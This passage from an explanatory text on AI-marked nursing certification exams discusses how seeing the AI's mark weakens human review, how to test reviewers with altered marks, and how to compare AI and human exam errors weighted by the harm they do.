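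Human review corrects more of the AI's errors when examiners don't see its mark first. Suppose the council uses the AI marker that always gives 6 points too few, and so wrongly fails 23 nurses in every 100. It sends every note that the AI marks between 55 and 65, about a third of them, to an examiner. If the examiners mark without seeing the AI's mark, and their marks stand, about 19 of the 23 nurses pass. If they see the AI's mark and settle on a figure that is 70% the AI's and 30% their own, only about 6 pass. The examiners would also agree more closely with the AI in the second case, so the council's agreement statistics would look better even though the review corrected fewer errors.

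The council could measure this pull by adding 50 notes to the reviewers' work without telling them, each with the AI's mark altered by 8 points, and counting how often they restore the right mark. Reviewers who leave most of the altered marks unchanged provide little check on the AI.

Blind review costs more and uses up some of the time that AI was meant to save. Williamson describes this difficulty. She lists three possible arrangements, which are second marking of all answers, second marking of some, and oversight of the statistics alone, and she treats how much human involvement is enough as an open question. She also sees a risk that certifiers will lose expertise as people mark less. A reviewer who no longer marks whole scripts may slowly come to accept the AI's idea of a good one.

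Even a perfect human reviewer can improve only the scoring link, so a certifier that answers every objection with "a person reviews the results" has usually addressed only one row of the table. An examiner who re-marks a handover note can't tell that a chatbot wrote it or make up for a telephone task that the exam left out. Nor can the examiner learn what a nurse would have said if the simulated patient had asked a clearer question, because that would require a second conversation, held by a human examiner.

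### Perfection or present human examining

An AI exam will make mistakes, but its defenders can fairly point out that human examiners do too. Requiring an AI exam to be perfect would mean keeping an older exam whose errors nobody has measured. Pupils in Estonia won 60% of their appeals in one year, and no one proposed abolishing human marking.

Critics can reply that the comparison favours whoever runs it. Human errors are usually scattered across examiners, while a single marker repeats the same faults. Human accuracy is often guessed, and "as good as examiners" may mean as good as examiners who share a prejudice. Williamson asks certifiers to decide whether they intend the AI to replicate human marking, flaws included, or to improve on it, because the two aims need different evidence. A council can use its examiners' marks as the standard if it claims only to match them, but to claim improvement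 it needs evidence from outside the marking, such as how many dangerous mistakes other nurses make when they act on a note.

The council should apply both tests. An exam that falls below the minimum the council set by judging harm is unfit, even if the old exam was worse. If the AI exam meets that minimum, the council compares it with the human exam on the same nurses, weighting errors by the harm they do. Suppose that in every 100 nurses the human exam wrongly passes 3 and wrongly fails 4, while the AI exam wrongly passes 2 and wrongly fails 10. The AI exam makes 12 errors and the human exam makes 7, but if each wrong pass counts as nine wrong fails, the AI exam does less harm, with a weighted total of 28 against 31.

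Two things could overturn that narrow win. If nearly all 10 wrong fails are speakers of one language, the marker fails the fairness row whatever its total. The human exam might also be the wrong comparison. If the council has examiners for only 8,000 of its 20,000 candidates a year, it may argue that the real alternative to AI is a long wait and understaffed wards. That argument is serious where examiners are truly scarce, as they may be in a small language or a remote region. But if the council has chosen not to train or pay enough examiners, the fair comparison is the human exam it could have run with the money it now pays the vendor.
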